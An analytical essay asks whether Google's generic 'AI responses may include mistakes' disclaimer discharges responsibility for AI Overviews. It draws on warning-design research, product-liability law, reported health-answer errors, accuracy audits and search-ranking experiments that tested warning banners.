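# Do generic error disclaimers discharge responsibility for AI answers placed at the top of search results?

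## What a generic AI disclaimer is and what it could be expected to do

An AI Overview is a summary that Google's software writes in response to a search and shows above the ordinary results. It is one kind of top-of-page answer, which is any direct answer a search engine shows above its list of links, including passages copied from a web page. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite a Google count of more than two billion users. Google shows the sentence "AI responses may include mistakes" with the feature and repeats it on the help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. The wording is the same whether the answer gives a film's release date or the dose of a drug. A generic disclaimer is a warning like this one, which does not vary with the chance that the answer is wrong.

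### One search and its answer

Suppose that in April 2026 someone asks Google what the astronauts of Artemis II, the Moon mission launched that month, are going to do. A block of prose headed "AI Overview" appears at the top of the page, above the usual list of results. Link symbols in the text lead to web pages that Google offers as support. If the answer is long, Google shows only the beginning until the reader presses "Show more". On health questions, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the error warning appears only after the reader presses "Show more", below the answer in smaller, lighter type. The layout keeps changing. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced changes in May 2026 to how Google shows links in these answers, and *Google Testing Making AI Overviews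 Into AI Mode Responses* (Schwartz, 2026) reported a test in August in which the fuller answer loads without the extra press.

Google makes the answer in two steps. Its software first searches for pages using the reader's query and related queries written by a language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, for which the extra queries might concern herbicides or ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The model then writes an answer from the retrieved pages. Engineers call this combination retrieval-augmented generation.

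The retrieved pages make a faithful sentence more likely but do not guarantee one. The model can mix up information from two pages, or add a detail from its training that none of the pages contains. Xu and colleagues found an Overview that described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page described a loop around it without entering lunar orbit. Another Overview listed Coachella festival tickets as on sale at AXS, which none of the cited pages mentioned. The model can also misread a page or treat a joke as fact, as Google's 2024 post *AI Overviews* conceded after the feature had recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza.

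Xu and colleagues split 7,491 Overviews from March and April 2026 into 98,020 separate claims and checked each against the cited pages. They found no adequate support for 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% no cited page mentioned the claim, for 2.7% a cited page contradicted it, and for the remaining 1.4% the cited pages disagreed among themselves. The total is best read as an upper limit because the researchers could not read social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the figure would drop to about 5.3%. A supported claim can still be false if the page is wrong. A generic disclaimer reads the same under every Overview, but the share of supported claims varied widely. In 3,141 of the Overviews every claim had support, while in 205 fewer than half did.

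### What the disclaimer is for, and what it might discharge

A company may have three purposes in printing a generic disclaimer. It may want to inform users, so that they check an answer before relying on it. Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT described this purpose to the Guardian, in remarks reprinted by MIT News, saying that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust". The company may also want to shift blame, so that it can say the user was warned if an answer turns out to be wrong. Or it may have to meet a legal duty to disclose, where a legislature or regulator has prescribed a notice. A disclaimer can serve one purpose and fail another. For example, a notice in the prescribed form meets the legal duty even if no user reads it and learns that answers may be wrong.

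"Responsibility" also has three meanings here. Moral responsibility concerns whether the company deserves blame for a harm, which depends on what it could foresee, what it could reasonably have done to prevent it, and how much choice the user had. Google's help page statement that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" is candid, but it also shows that the company foresaw the errors, which ordinarily strengthens its duty to take care. Legal responsibility concerns whether a court or regulator can make the company pay, correct the error or stop the practice, and it varies with the country and the kind of claim. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported one such decision. The duty to design safely applies earlier, while the company is still choosing what to build, and the company can breach it before anyone is harmed.

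### The steps between a warning and a changed decision

Product safety researchers treat a warning as a message that has to get through a series of stages. The best-known version of this idea is the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which Michael Wogalter, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, developed with colleagues. In this model, a source sends the warning through a channel to a receiver. Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* describes what has to happen next. The receiver must notice the warning and keep paying attention to it, understand and remember it, believe it (a stage that also covers attitudes), and be motivated to follow it before acting on it. Conzola and Wogalter's *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* adds that processing can stop at any stage.

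A disclaimer can fail to affect readers at several stages, and the losses compound. In an invented example, half of all readers notice the disclaimer, four in five of those understand it, four in five of those believe it applies to the answer in front of them, and half of those check the answer. Although at least half of the remaining readers pass each stage, the disclaimer changes the behavior of only 16 in 100 readers.

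Readers must notice a disclaimer before it can affect them. To get warnings noticed, Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, recommend large bold print, high contrast, colour, borders, and placement close to the hazard in space and time. In one experiment they review, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the file cabinet they were handling. A disclaimer in small, pale type beneath an answer goes against most of this advice, and readers reach it only after reading the answer, if at all.

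Google's sentence is easy to understand but lacks most of what Wogalter and colleagues recommend for a warning. They list four components, which are a signal word such as "Caution", a description of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it, and an instruction for avoiding it. They also recommend making the consequences specific, as in "Severe lung injury can result" rather than a general statement that people could be injured. "AI responses may include mistakes" describes a hazard in very general terms and has none of the other components. Google's help page does tell people to check important information in more than one place and follow the links, but few people are likely to be on that page in the middle of a search.

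Getting readers to believe the warning is harder, because they have to think it applies to this particular answer when the last twenty may have been fine. They also pay less attention to a warning they see repeatedly, an effect known as habituation. Readers then need motivation to act on the warning. The obvious way to act is to open the sources, and the median Overview in the audit by Xu and colleagues cited eight. A reader who wants to establish that a claim appears in none of the sources has to open every one. The feature is attractive because it spares people this work. In a randomized field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews cut clicks on the ordinary results by 38%.

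### Design, guard, warn

Safety engineers try first to design a hazard out of a product, then to put a guard between the hazard and the user, and only then to warn. Laughery and Wogalter (2020), in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, explain that warnings come last because they are the least reliable, since people may miss them, misunderstand them, or understand them and carry on anyway. Their clearest example is a turkey fryer, a pot of hot oil on a three-legged stand. The manual advises owners to keep children and pets away. A fourth leg or a ring around the base would cost little and make the stand much harder to tip over, even for people who never open the manual.

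The car seat that reclines almost flat is a less clear-cut case. A passenger lying back in a moving car gets little protection from the belt, most people do not know this, and manufacturers warn of it in the owner's manual. They could limit the angle, or fit a switch that stops the car from being driven while the seat is down. They have kept the feature because they believe customers want it, and because a tired driver can pull over and sleep. Laughery and Wogalter accept that these reasons matter. They also hold that design, guarding and warning can be combined, since a well-designed and well-guarded product may still need a warning.

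In search, designing the hazard out would mean building a system that drops any claim it cannot match to a retrieved page. Guarding would mean withholding the Overview where an error is likely or costly, and leaving the reader with the links. Google already does some of both. It ties the model to retrieved pages, and says it shows Overviews only where it has high confidence in their quality and withholds them on sensitive or dangerous topics. The audit partly supports this. Overviews appeared for 7.5% of trending political queries but 26.6% of health queries, and health claims were the best supported of any category, at 94.8%. The disclaimer is therefore not Google's only safeguard, and the dispute is over whether Google could reasonably remove more of the remaining errors or whether a warning is all that anyone can fairly ask for.

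Manufacturers face nearly the same question under American product law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "Restatements" of the law that courts often follow but need not. Its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (section 2, comment l) requires a safer design, where one is reasonable, if a warning would leave "a significant residuum" of the risks that design could remove. Where no safer design is reasonable, adequate warnings are normally enough. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on warnings and dangerous designs, contrasts this with comment j in the previous Restatement, under which a seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and heed it.

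Courts had taken a similar position. In *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), a Massachusetts court held that a designer who could prevent serious injury by a slight change "may not avoid liability by simply warning". In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the manufacturer knew of a safer tire design, and the injured man could have avoided the accident by following the warnings. The Texas Supreme Court still refused to treat an adequate warning as conclusive proof that the product was not defective. These rulings concern bodily injury from physical goods. It is unsettled whether an AI answer is a "product" in this sense, so for search engines, comment l is more a well-tested way of reasoning than a binding rule.

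In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”* quotes Ralph Barnett, an early proponent of the safety hierarchy, who wrote in 1985 that it was "born out of consensus, not research". Barnett argued that cars and aircraft have hundreds of hazards that designers cannot remove, and that warning about all of them would make the warnings ineffective. The magazine adds that the hierarchy gives manufacturers no criterion for deciding when a warning is good enough. Both points apply to AI Overviews. The median Overview contains twelve claims, and putting a caution on each would be no more useful than a single caution.

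### Less trust and better judgement

Even if a generic disclaimer makes users warier of AI answers, they may be no better off. Suppose a user has been accepting every answer, and 10 out of 100 are wrong. The warning leads the user to reject 30 answers, but it doesn't show which ones to reject, so the choice is close to random. On average, the user rejects 27 right answers and 3 wrong ones. Of the 70 answers still accepted, 7 are wrong, which is the same one-in-ten error rate as before. If the system had instead marked 30 answers as doubtful, including 8 of the 10 errors, and the user had rejected those, only 2 of the 70 accepted answers would be wrong.

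Trust fell by the same amount in both cases, but only in the second did the user come closer to appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. The improvement came from answer-specific uncertainty, a signal that varies with the estimated chance of error. The difference also matters in practice. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found, in an experiment with 4,927 Americans, that people trusted the same text less when told that AI had written it. Adding reference links raised their trust again, and broken or invented links raised it just as much as valid ones.

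A generic warning may still help, because users have information that the search engine lacks about how much an error would matter to them. A user who heeds the warning can check an answer about a drug dose and skip checking one about a film. This is a sensible way to limit effort, but it selects answers by how harmful an error would be, not by how likely one is. Users remain exposed to overreliance, meaning that they act on a wrong answer they should have checked, when an error would do more harm than they realize.

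### The case for a plain warning

The case for the disclaimer starts from the fact that no source of answers is free of error. Xu and colleagues, who criticise Google on several counts, regard unsupported claims as inherent in current generative AI and do not think Google can fully solve the problem. A standard of perfection would rule out encyclopaedias as well as AI answers. The answers also have value. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, credits AI health information with plain language, availability around the clock and wider access for people who face language or literacy barriers. How much users gain is less certain. Search Engine Land's *Google explains how it is improving its AI Overviews* reported Google's 2024 claim that people were more satisfied with their search results, but Agarwal and Sen found no gain in satisfaction.

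Another argument for disclaimers is that they respect the user. Product law leaves room for people to knowingly choose a cheaper or riskier product, and Ausness (2014), in *Danger Is My Business*, counts personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that may sometimes prevail over safety. On this view, an adult can read "may include mistakes", consider the stakes, and decide whether a quick answer is good enough. Withholding the answer from everyone because some people won't check it would be paternalistic toward the careful majority. Comment l also supports this view for errors that remain after reasonable design.

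This argument is good for people who choose to open a chatbot, but weaker for search, where the answer arrives unrequested. Google does not let users turn AI Overviews off, though they can select a "Web" filter after searching to see only links. Readers also cannot always tell that an answer is AI-generated. *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in October that the label had vanished from some desktop results while remaining on mobile ones. Readers who do not know that AI wrote an answer have little reason to look for a warning about AI.

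## Google's AI health answers and the warning behind "Show more"

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that it had run a range of medical searches and shown the AI Overviews to charities, medical experts and patient information groups, who judged several of them misleading or wrong. *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, dates the report to 2 January. In February the Guardian reported on Google's warning about the answers.

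### The disputed answers

One Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that specialists told the Guardian this was the opposite of standard advice. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK feared that a patient who followed the Overview's advice might take in too few calories, struggle to gain weight, and then be unable to tolerate chemotherapy or potentially life-saving surgery.

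The Overviews about liver blood tests listed normal values without accounting for nationality, sex, ethnicity or age, so the same list could be right for some readers and dangerous for others. Pamela Healy, chief executive of the British Liver Trust, called the answers "alarming". She worried that people with serious liver disease would compare their results with the list, wrongly conclude that they were fine, and skip their follow-up appointments.

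An AI Overview on vaginal cancer listed the Pap test, or cervical smear, as a relevant test, but it screens for cervical cancer. Athena Lamnisos, who runs the cancer charity the Eve Appeal, called the answer "completely wrong information" in a *Guardian* report covered by Search Engine Journal. A woman with symptoms of vaginal cancer could wrongly take a recent clear smear as reassurance that she does not have the disease.

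The mental health charity Mind raised similar concerns about answers on psychosis and eating disorders, and thought some could lead people to avoid seeking help. The Guardian also found that repeating a search later could produce a different summary, drawn from different sources. A patient who wants to show a doctor a summary may therefore be unable to find it again.

### What Google answered and what it withdrew

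Google disputed the examples and the conclusion. A spokesperson said that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", but that as far as the company could tell, the answers linked "to well-known, reputable sources" and recommended seeking expert advice. Google also said that the "vast majority" of Overviews were factual and helpful, and that it kept improving them. It said their accuracy was "on a par" with that of other search features such as featured snippets, the passages that Google copies from a web page and shows above the links. Google said it would act under its policies when an Overview misread a page or missed context.

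The complaint that the screenshots were incomplete is fair if the missing part corrected the error. But Google cuts long Overviews short until the reader presses "Show more". If that is why the screenshots were incomplete, they showed what a reader first sees on the page.

Google's point about sources has better support. Xu and colleagues rated the websites that Overviews cited in March and April 2026 on a 0-to-1 scale built from several sets of expert and public ratings of news sites. The cited sites averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary links on the same results pages. Most of that advantage came from weak links further down the page, since the first link scored slightly higher than the Overview's sources. But the researchers also found that source quality was largely independent of whether the claims matched the sources. A link to a respected hospital is therefore weak evidence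 that the sentence beside it reflects what the hospital wrote.

Within days Google removed the Overviews for two searches, which asked for the normal range of liver blood tests and of "liver function tests". Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of "Dangerous" Medical Information* reported that Google declined to comment on individual removals and said it works on "broad improvements" where Overviews miss context. eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* (2026) reported the withdrawals on 12 January. By February, Google had removed Overviews for some medical searches but not all.

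Withdrawing the answers is what safety engineering calls a "guard", and it worked for anyone who typed those words. But Google withdrew them only after a newspaper had found the errors, and it had long recognised health as a risk. In 2024, after the glue-on-pizza episode, Google said in a statement reproduced by 9to5Google that it already had "strong guardrails" for news and health and had further tightened the conditions for showing health Overviews.

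### The warning at the end of the answer

The February report, which the Irish Examiner reprinted, found that Google showed no warning with its medical advice until a reader expanded the answer. Google put a small, pale note at the end of the expanded text, saying that the answer was "for informational purposes only", that readers should consult a professional for advice or a diagnosis, and that "AI responses may include mistakes".

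This note is better than the bare sentence about mistakes because it includes an instruction, but placing it behind "Show more" undoes much of that advantage. Readers who are satisfied with the short answer and leave the page never see the note, and they are probably the ones who need it most.

Google had previously said that its Overviews would tell people when they needed an expert's advice or should verify an answer. It did not deny the Guardian's account of where the warning appeared or how it looked, but a spokesperson called it "inaccurate to suggest" that Overviews do not encourage people to seek medical advice, because "in addition to a clear disclaimer" their text frequently mentions seeking medical attention when appropriate.

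This is Google's strongest reply. Unlike a fixed note at the bottom of the page, advice inside an answer is in ordinary type, next to the matter it concerns, and can name the symptom that calls for a doctor. But "frequently" and "when appropriate" don't specify how often such advice appears, and its inclusion depends on the same model that wrote the answer. If the model wrongly treats a liver result as normal, it may also leave out the advice to see a doctor. Nor does such advice address every kind of error. A pancreatic cancer patient given wrong dietary advice already has doctors, but is unlikely to call them before deciding what to eat.

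### The argument for interrupting trust

Pat Pataranutaporn, the MIT researcher who told the Guardian that disclaimers disrupt automatic trust, based that view on two sources of error. The model can invent information or produce answers that users would like to hear. The user may leave out relevant facts, misjudge a symptom, or ask the wrong question, so even a model that made no mistakes could give an answer that did not fit the patient. Pataranutaporn concluded that a disclaimer is an "intervention point", at which a person stops accepting the answer and starts to examine it.

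The second half of this argument is more useful for judging a health warning. A search engine can compare its answer with web pages, but it cannot account for the age of a person asking about liver tests, or a drug they take, if they did not mention it. Only the reader can supply that information, and a warning could prompt them to do so if it mentioned what was missing. "AI responses may include mistakes" directs attention to faults in the software, so a reader who trusts the software has no reason to ask whether their question gave enough information.

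Sonali Sharma, a researcher at Stanford University, told the Guardian that a warning at the end comes too late because the summary is at the top of the page and feels complete, which reassures people and discourages them from searching further or pressing "Show more". She added that Overviews often mix correct and incorrect information, which readers cannot tell apart unless they already know the subject. Tom Bishop of Anthony Nolan, a blood cancer charity, wanted the disclaimer to be the first thing on the page, in type as large as the rest. Readers would then see the warning, but those who don't know the subject still couldn't tell which parts of the answer are wrong.

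Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, also wanted prominent disclaimers, but she blamed Google for designing Overviews "for speed, not accuracy". If she is right, moving the warning up the page would improve the display without fixing the cause of the errors. All these experts were making predictions about readers, which experiments on labels and warnings can test.

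### Fewer medical disclaimers in chatbots

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma and colleagues had already studied how often AI models attach medical disclaimers to their replies. They gave 500 medical questions to models from 2022 to 2025. They also gave 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions to models that can interpret pictures. They searched the replies for statements that the model was not a doctor or could not replace one.

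The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

The study counted only disclaimers in the reply itself and excluded any permanent line about mistakes elsewhere in the chatbot window. Its figures are therefore a good guide to how often chatbots include medical caution within the answer, the kind of warning Google cited in its defence, though not to whether users see any warning at all. Such caution had become rare among chatbots by 2025. The study did not cover AI Overviews, so Google's claim that they "frequently" include it may still be accurate.

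Users who see "I am not a doctor" in an answer about the number of bones in the hand learn to skip the disclaimer, so companies have reason to cut it from such answers. That could explain part of the decline. But a careful company would keep the disclaimer for risky questions, and at an overall rate of about 1% on medical questions and scans, very few risky questions can have received one.

### How the warning looks at the end of 2026

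Google has changed the warning several times. In May 2025 Android Authority (2025) reported that Google no longer hid the line about possible mistakes. That November, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) described a test of a much larger notice at the bottom of the Overview. The notice read "Double-check important information", advised people to look in multiple places, and had a "Learn more" button. Three months later the Guardian found the small, pale note on health answers, so Google had evidently not adopted the larger notice for them. In April 2026 Popular Science's *Study* quoted the fine print as "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses", which adds an instruction to the general statement.

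Since then, Google has mainly changed the answer around the warning. In August, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* that Google had begun to open some Overviews in full, without the reader pressing "Show more". By 11 November it was doing so for all searches for definitions, according to *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default* (Schwartz, 2026). Readers can reach a note at the end of such an answer without pressing anything, but they still reach it last, after more text than before. Neither report describes the note under a health answer. The safest conclusion is that at the end of 2026 Google still uses a generic disclaimer, and that how easy it is to reach depends on the search.

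In November, Google also released a document on accuracy and links in its AI features, which describes automatic checks made before anyone sees an answer. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode*, quotes its account of a step called corroboration, in which the model cites and links to the pages that support what it has written. By contrast, Google told website owners in October to fact-check all AI-generated content by hand before publishing it, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines*. Google could not have a person read each Overview first, because it writes them on demand. Still, its advice to others shows that it does not regard unreviewed AI text, which includes Overviews, as ready for readers.

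### How often Overviews are wrong

A handful of bad health answers is not enough to calculate an error rate. The most prominent attempt to measure one was by Oumi, an AI start-up that the New York Times asked to test Overviews. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Overviews used Google's Gemini 2 model, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

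According to Oumi's blog post, software typed in each question, expanded the Overview, and collected its text and the linked passages. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the answer with the known one, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the linked passages supported each claim. By this test, accuracy improved between October and February, but the share of correct answers containing something that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Only 39% of the February Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

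Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said that the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that Google also objected to one AI system grading another. The objection about the questions is the strongest. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong in a screening round, so the set is harder than ordinary searches and probably makes Overviews look worse than they are.

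The other objections matter less. Google prefers its own cleaned-up version of the test, which has about a quarter of the questions, but Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. Oumi staff also checked a sample of the AI verdicts by hand and found few errors, although the one sample that the post describes in detail had only 25 Overviews. The test was lenient in that an Overview could pass by answering the question correctly, even if it got other details wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an answer that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's age at death correctly but the date wrongly.

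The audit by Xu and colleagues is the better guide to unsupported claims. It used 55,393 trending searches, of which 13.7% produced an Overview. It found that 11.0% of claims were unsupported, compared with about 33% in Oumi's February test. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two teams defined support. Oumi checked each claim against the linked passage alone, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of every cited page they could collect. A claim supported elsewhere on the page would therefore count as unsupported only in Oumi's test. The two teams also used different questions.

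Xu and colleagues also relied on an AI grader, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, but tested it more thoroughly. Two people independently reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 from each category, and the final human judgement matched the grader's in 98. Both errors favoured Google. The step that split Overviews into claims was weaker, missing about 17% of the facts in a sample of 100 Overviews.

Neither study settles the dispute over health. The audit's high score for health claims comes from only 74 Overviews, all on trending topics, which are unlikely to include liver enzymes. Support is also the wrong test for the liver answers, because an Overview that accurately copied a reference range from a respectable page would count as fully supported but could still mislead a reader for whom the range was wrong.

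Oumi's figures also show how much work double-checking takes. At 91% accuracy, a reader has to check about eleven answers to find a wrong one, and the links are a poor tool for finding it. In the February test, about 9 of every 100 Overviews were wrong, and about 51 were right but included something that the linked pages did not fully support. A reader who distrusted every answer with such a gap would reject at least five right answers for each wrong one. Checking only the main claim would work better, because many of the gaps concern side details.

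### The error rate at Google's scale

Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, but it has not said how many produce an Overview, so any count of wrong answers is an estimate. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumed that half of all searches produce one and applied Oumi's 9% error rate, which gave about 616 million wrong answers a day.

The audit suggests a lower figure. If 13.7% of searches produce an Overview, Google shows about 685 billion a year, and a 9% error rate gives roughly 170 million wrong answers a day, or seven million an hour. Ordinary searches may be easier than SimpleQA, but even a 2% error rate, chosen purely for illustration, would give about 38 million a day. The share of searches that produce an Overview is as uncertain as the error rate. Trending searches include many sports fixtures and names, which seldom produce an Overview, whereas 64.7%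 of the searches phrased as questions did. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs that found Overviews on 44.1% of medical searches.

These totals count answers shown, and most of the errors probably did no harm. A wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum, one of the mistakes the New York Times found, counts as much as a wrong diet for a cancer patient. The error rate has probably changed because Google announced another model update for Search, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in November 2026.

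Between October and February, the share of wrong answers in Oumi's test fell from 15% to 9%, so Google removed two in every five errors without readers having to do anything. To match that improvement in design, a disclaimer would have to get readers to catch two in every five wrong answers themselves, without rejecting right ones.

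## Search-ranking experiments: how much the top position persuades, and what a warning undoes

Readers may trust an AI Overview simply because Google puts it first. A position effect is the extra attention, clicks or belief that an item gains from its place on the page rather than its content. If the effect is large, a warning about mistakes has to counteract the answer's placement as well as its fluency. Researchers have studied position effects in search for two decades, mostly with ordinary lists of links, and one team tested whether warnings reduce them.

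### Separating trust in rank from the quality of the top result

People click the first link far more often than any other. They may trust the ranking, or they may judge each link on its merits and choose the first because search engines try to put the best page there. To separate the two explanations, researchers keep the results the same and change their order. If readers still click the first link when the better page has moved to second place, they are trusting the rank rather than judging quality.

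Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, ran this test on students at Cornell University. They tracked the students' eye movements as they searched Google for the answers to ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. In the main experiment, software between the browser and Google showed some students Google's own order, some the top two results swapped, and some the whole page in reverse. None of the students suspected anything. Judges separately ranked the results by how promising they looked, so the researchers could compare a result's position with its judged quality.

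In an earlier round with unaltered pages, students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first much more, so failing to see the second result does not explain the gap. On the normal and swapped pages combined, students favored the first result even when the judges rated it no better than the second. In searches where a student clicked only one of the two, students chose the first result 34 times out of 36 when the judges rated it better, but chose the second only 9 times out of 24 when the judges preferred that one. When the judges rated the two equally, students chose the first 20 times and the second 4 times.

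Only 22 students took part in this experiment, and one student who always clicks the top link can contribute several of those clicks. The direction of the effect is credible, but its size is uncertain. Students who saw reversed pages looked at more results, and the average position of the links they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03, so they were not following rank blindly, but they still ended up with worse pages. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) describes the same pattern of closer scrutiny that did not fully make up for a poor ranking, but the two papers share five authors, so the later one is not independent confirmation.

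When Guan and Cutrell (2007) moved the result people needed down the page in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, people searched for longer and found it less often. The effect may have weakened since then, judging by the title of a later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*.

*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* proposes that people learn to trust the top search result through daily use. Most searches are for simple facts, and the top result nearly always has the right answer. People then carry this trust over to questions that have no simple answer. On this account, the habit is sensible but sometimes misleads them. An AI Overview benefits from the same habit because it appears in the same place, although its text is newly written and has no track record.

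### Medical decisions after good and bad results

Clicking a result takes little effort, so a harder test is whether search results change a decision. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) asked 60 students about ten treatments, including melatonin for jet lag and cinnamon for diabetes. For each one, the students answered that it helps, that it does not help, or that the evidence is inconclusive. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence on a treatment, and used only treatments for which the correct answer was "helps" or "does not help". Each student judged two treatments without search results and eight after seeing a page of ten results. On each page, eight results supported one side and two supported the other.

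Students were right 43% of the time without seeing any search results. Accuracy rose to 65% after results pages that favored the right answer and fell to 23% after pages that favored the wrong one. Random guessing among the three options would have given 33%. For cinnamon, which does not help diabetes, half of the students who saw no results answered correctly, but none of the 24 who saw a misleading page did. After misleading pages, students who said they knew a treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest, but they still did no better than students who had seen no results.

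These large differences come from content, because the researchers changed what the pages contained. They tested position separately by placing the highest correct result either first or third. On pages that favored the correct answer, accuracy was 70% with a correct result at the top and 59% with two wrong results above it. On pages that favored the wrong answer, accuracy was 23% in both cases. The overall effect of position was not statistically significant, though a study of 60 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

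The 59% figure is mildly reassuring. Students whose first two results were wrong still did better than students with no results, because the next eight were correct. But those correct results help only students who read that far, and students who reached harmful conclusions, meaning the opposite of the truth, had opened fewer results on average than those who answered correctly (3.02 compared with 3.73). Less careful students may both open fewer results and make worse decisions, so the figures do not prove that opening more would have helped.

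### Rankings and votes

The best-known ranking experiments concern elections. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, reported five experiments in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, said whom they would vote for, looked up the candidates on a mock search engine, and then stated their choice again. In the American experiments, everyone could reach the same 30 pages. One group saw them ranked from most favourable to one candidate to most favourable to the rival, another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw pages that alternated between the two candidates.

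Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. The researchers could also hide the bias, for example by placing one page that favoured the rival candidate third or fourth. According to Communications of the ACM, 0% to 25% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed bias, depending on the experiment's design.

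The percentages are easy to misread because they use an unusual measure called vote manipulation power. If *x* people already preferred the candidate whom their list favoured, and *x′* preferred that candidate after searching, then

vote manipulation power = (*x′* − *x*) / *x*.

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig works through the first experiment, using two groups of 34 people. Support for candidate A rose from 8 to 22 in the group whose list favoured A, and support for candidate B rose from 23 to 24 in the group whose list favoured B. Together the favoured candidates went from 31 votes to 46, an increase of 48%, which is the "vote manipulation power". But the net gain of 15 votes was only 22% of the 68 participants, and 14 of those votes went to candidate A.

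### Setting a warning against the ranking

Two years later Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested whether a warning could undo the shift. They used Britain's 2015 election, with David Cameron and Ed Miliband as the candidates, and recruited 3,600 people online, 86% of them in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to see no alert, a mild alert or a detailed one.

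The mild alert was a banner above the results, with a caution symbol and a message saying that the ranking was biased toward a named candidate. The detailed alert added a marker beside every result to show which candidate it favoured. The banner was accurate for each page, so participants whose results alternated between the candidates read that the page did not appear to be biased.

| Condition | Vote manipulation power | Switched to the favoured candidate | Switched away |
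|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking, no alert | 39.0% | 22.8% | 3.6% |
| Biased ranking, banner | 22.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% |
| Biased ranking, banner and a marker on each result | 13.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |

The banner, a single sentence at the top of the page, removed 43% of the shift, and the detailed alert removed 65%. Only the alternating order eliminated it. Across the three groups that saw alternating results, 11.7% switched to Miliband and 9.8% to Cameron, so the changes nearly cancelled out. These results fit the safety engineers' rule that removing a hazard works better than warning about it, but they also suggest that warnings can substantially reduce even a strong position effect.

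The alerts seem to have worked differently. With the banner alone, the pattern of clicks and reading time down the list did not differ significantly from that with no alert, so participants apparently read much the same pages but gave them less weight. With markers, participants spent more time on the sixteenth result, where the list switched from favoring one candidate to favoring the other. The markers showed them where to find pages favoring the other candidate, and many read those pages.

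The detailed alert also increased the number of people who moved away from the favoured candidate. Epstein and colleagues suggest reactance, the tendency to push back against an attempt at persuasion. A simpler possibility is that the extra switches came from people who had finally seen the case for the other candidate, since about a tenth of the people who saw alternating results moved in each direction after ordinary reading.

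Noticing the bias was not enough to protect people. In the no-alert condition, 8.1% of participants mentioned bias when asked whether anything about the results had bothered them, and they shifted further toward the favoured candidate than the others did (vote manipulation power of 67.9% compared with 36.8%). The researchers think these participants may have taken the slant as an endorsement. Among people who saw the banner, those who mentioned bias shifted somewhat less than those who did not. A reader who senses that an answer is one-sided may therefore still need to be told that this is a fault.

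Google's disclaimer differs from the banner in timing and content, and both differences matter. Participants saw the banner before the results, whereas Google has often put its disclaimer after the answer. The banner also changed with the page and indicated which way to correct, so someone who read that a list was biased toward Cameron could lean toward Miliband. Google's warning that an answer "may include mistakes" doesn't indicate how readers should adjust their view.

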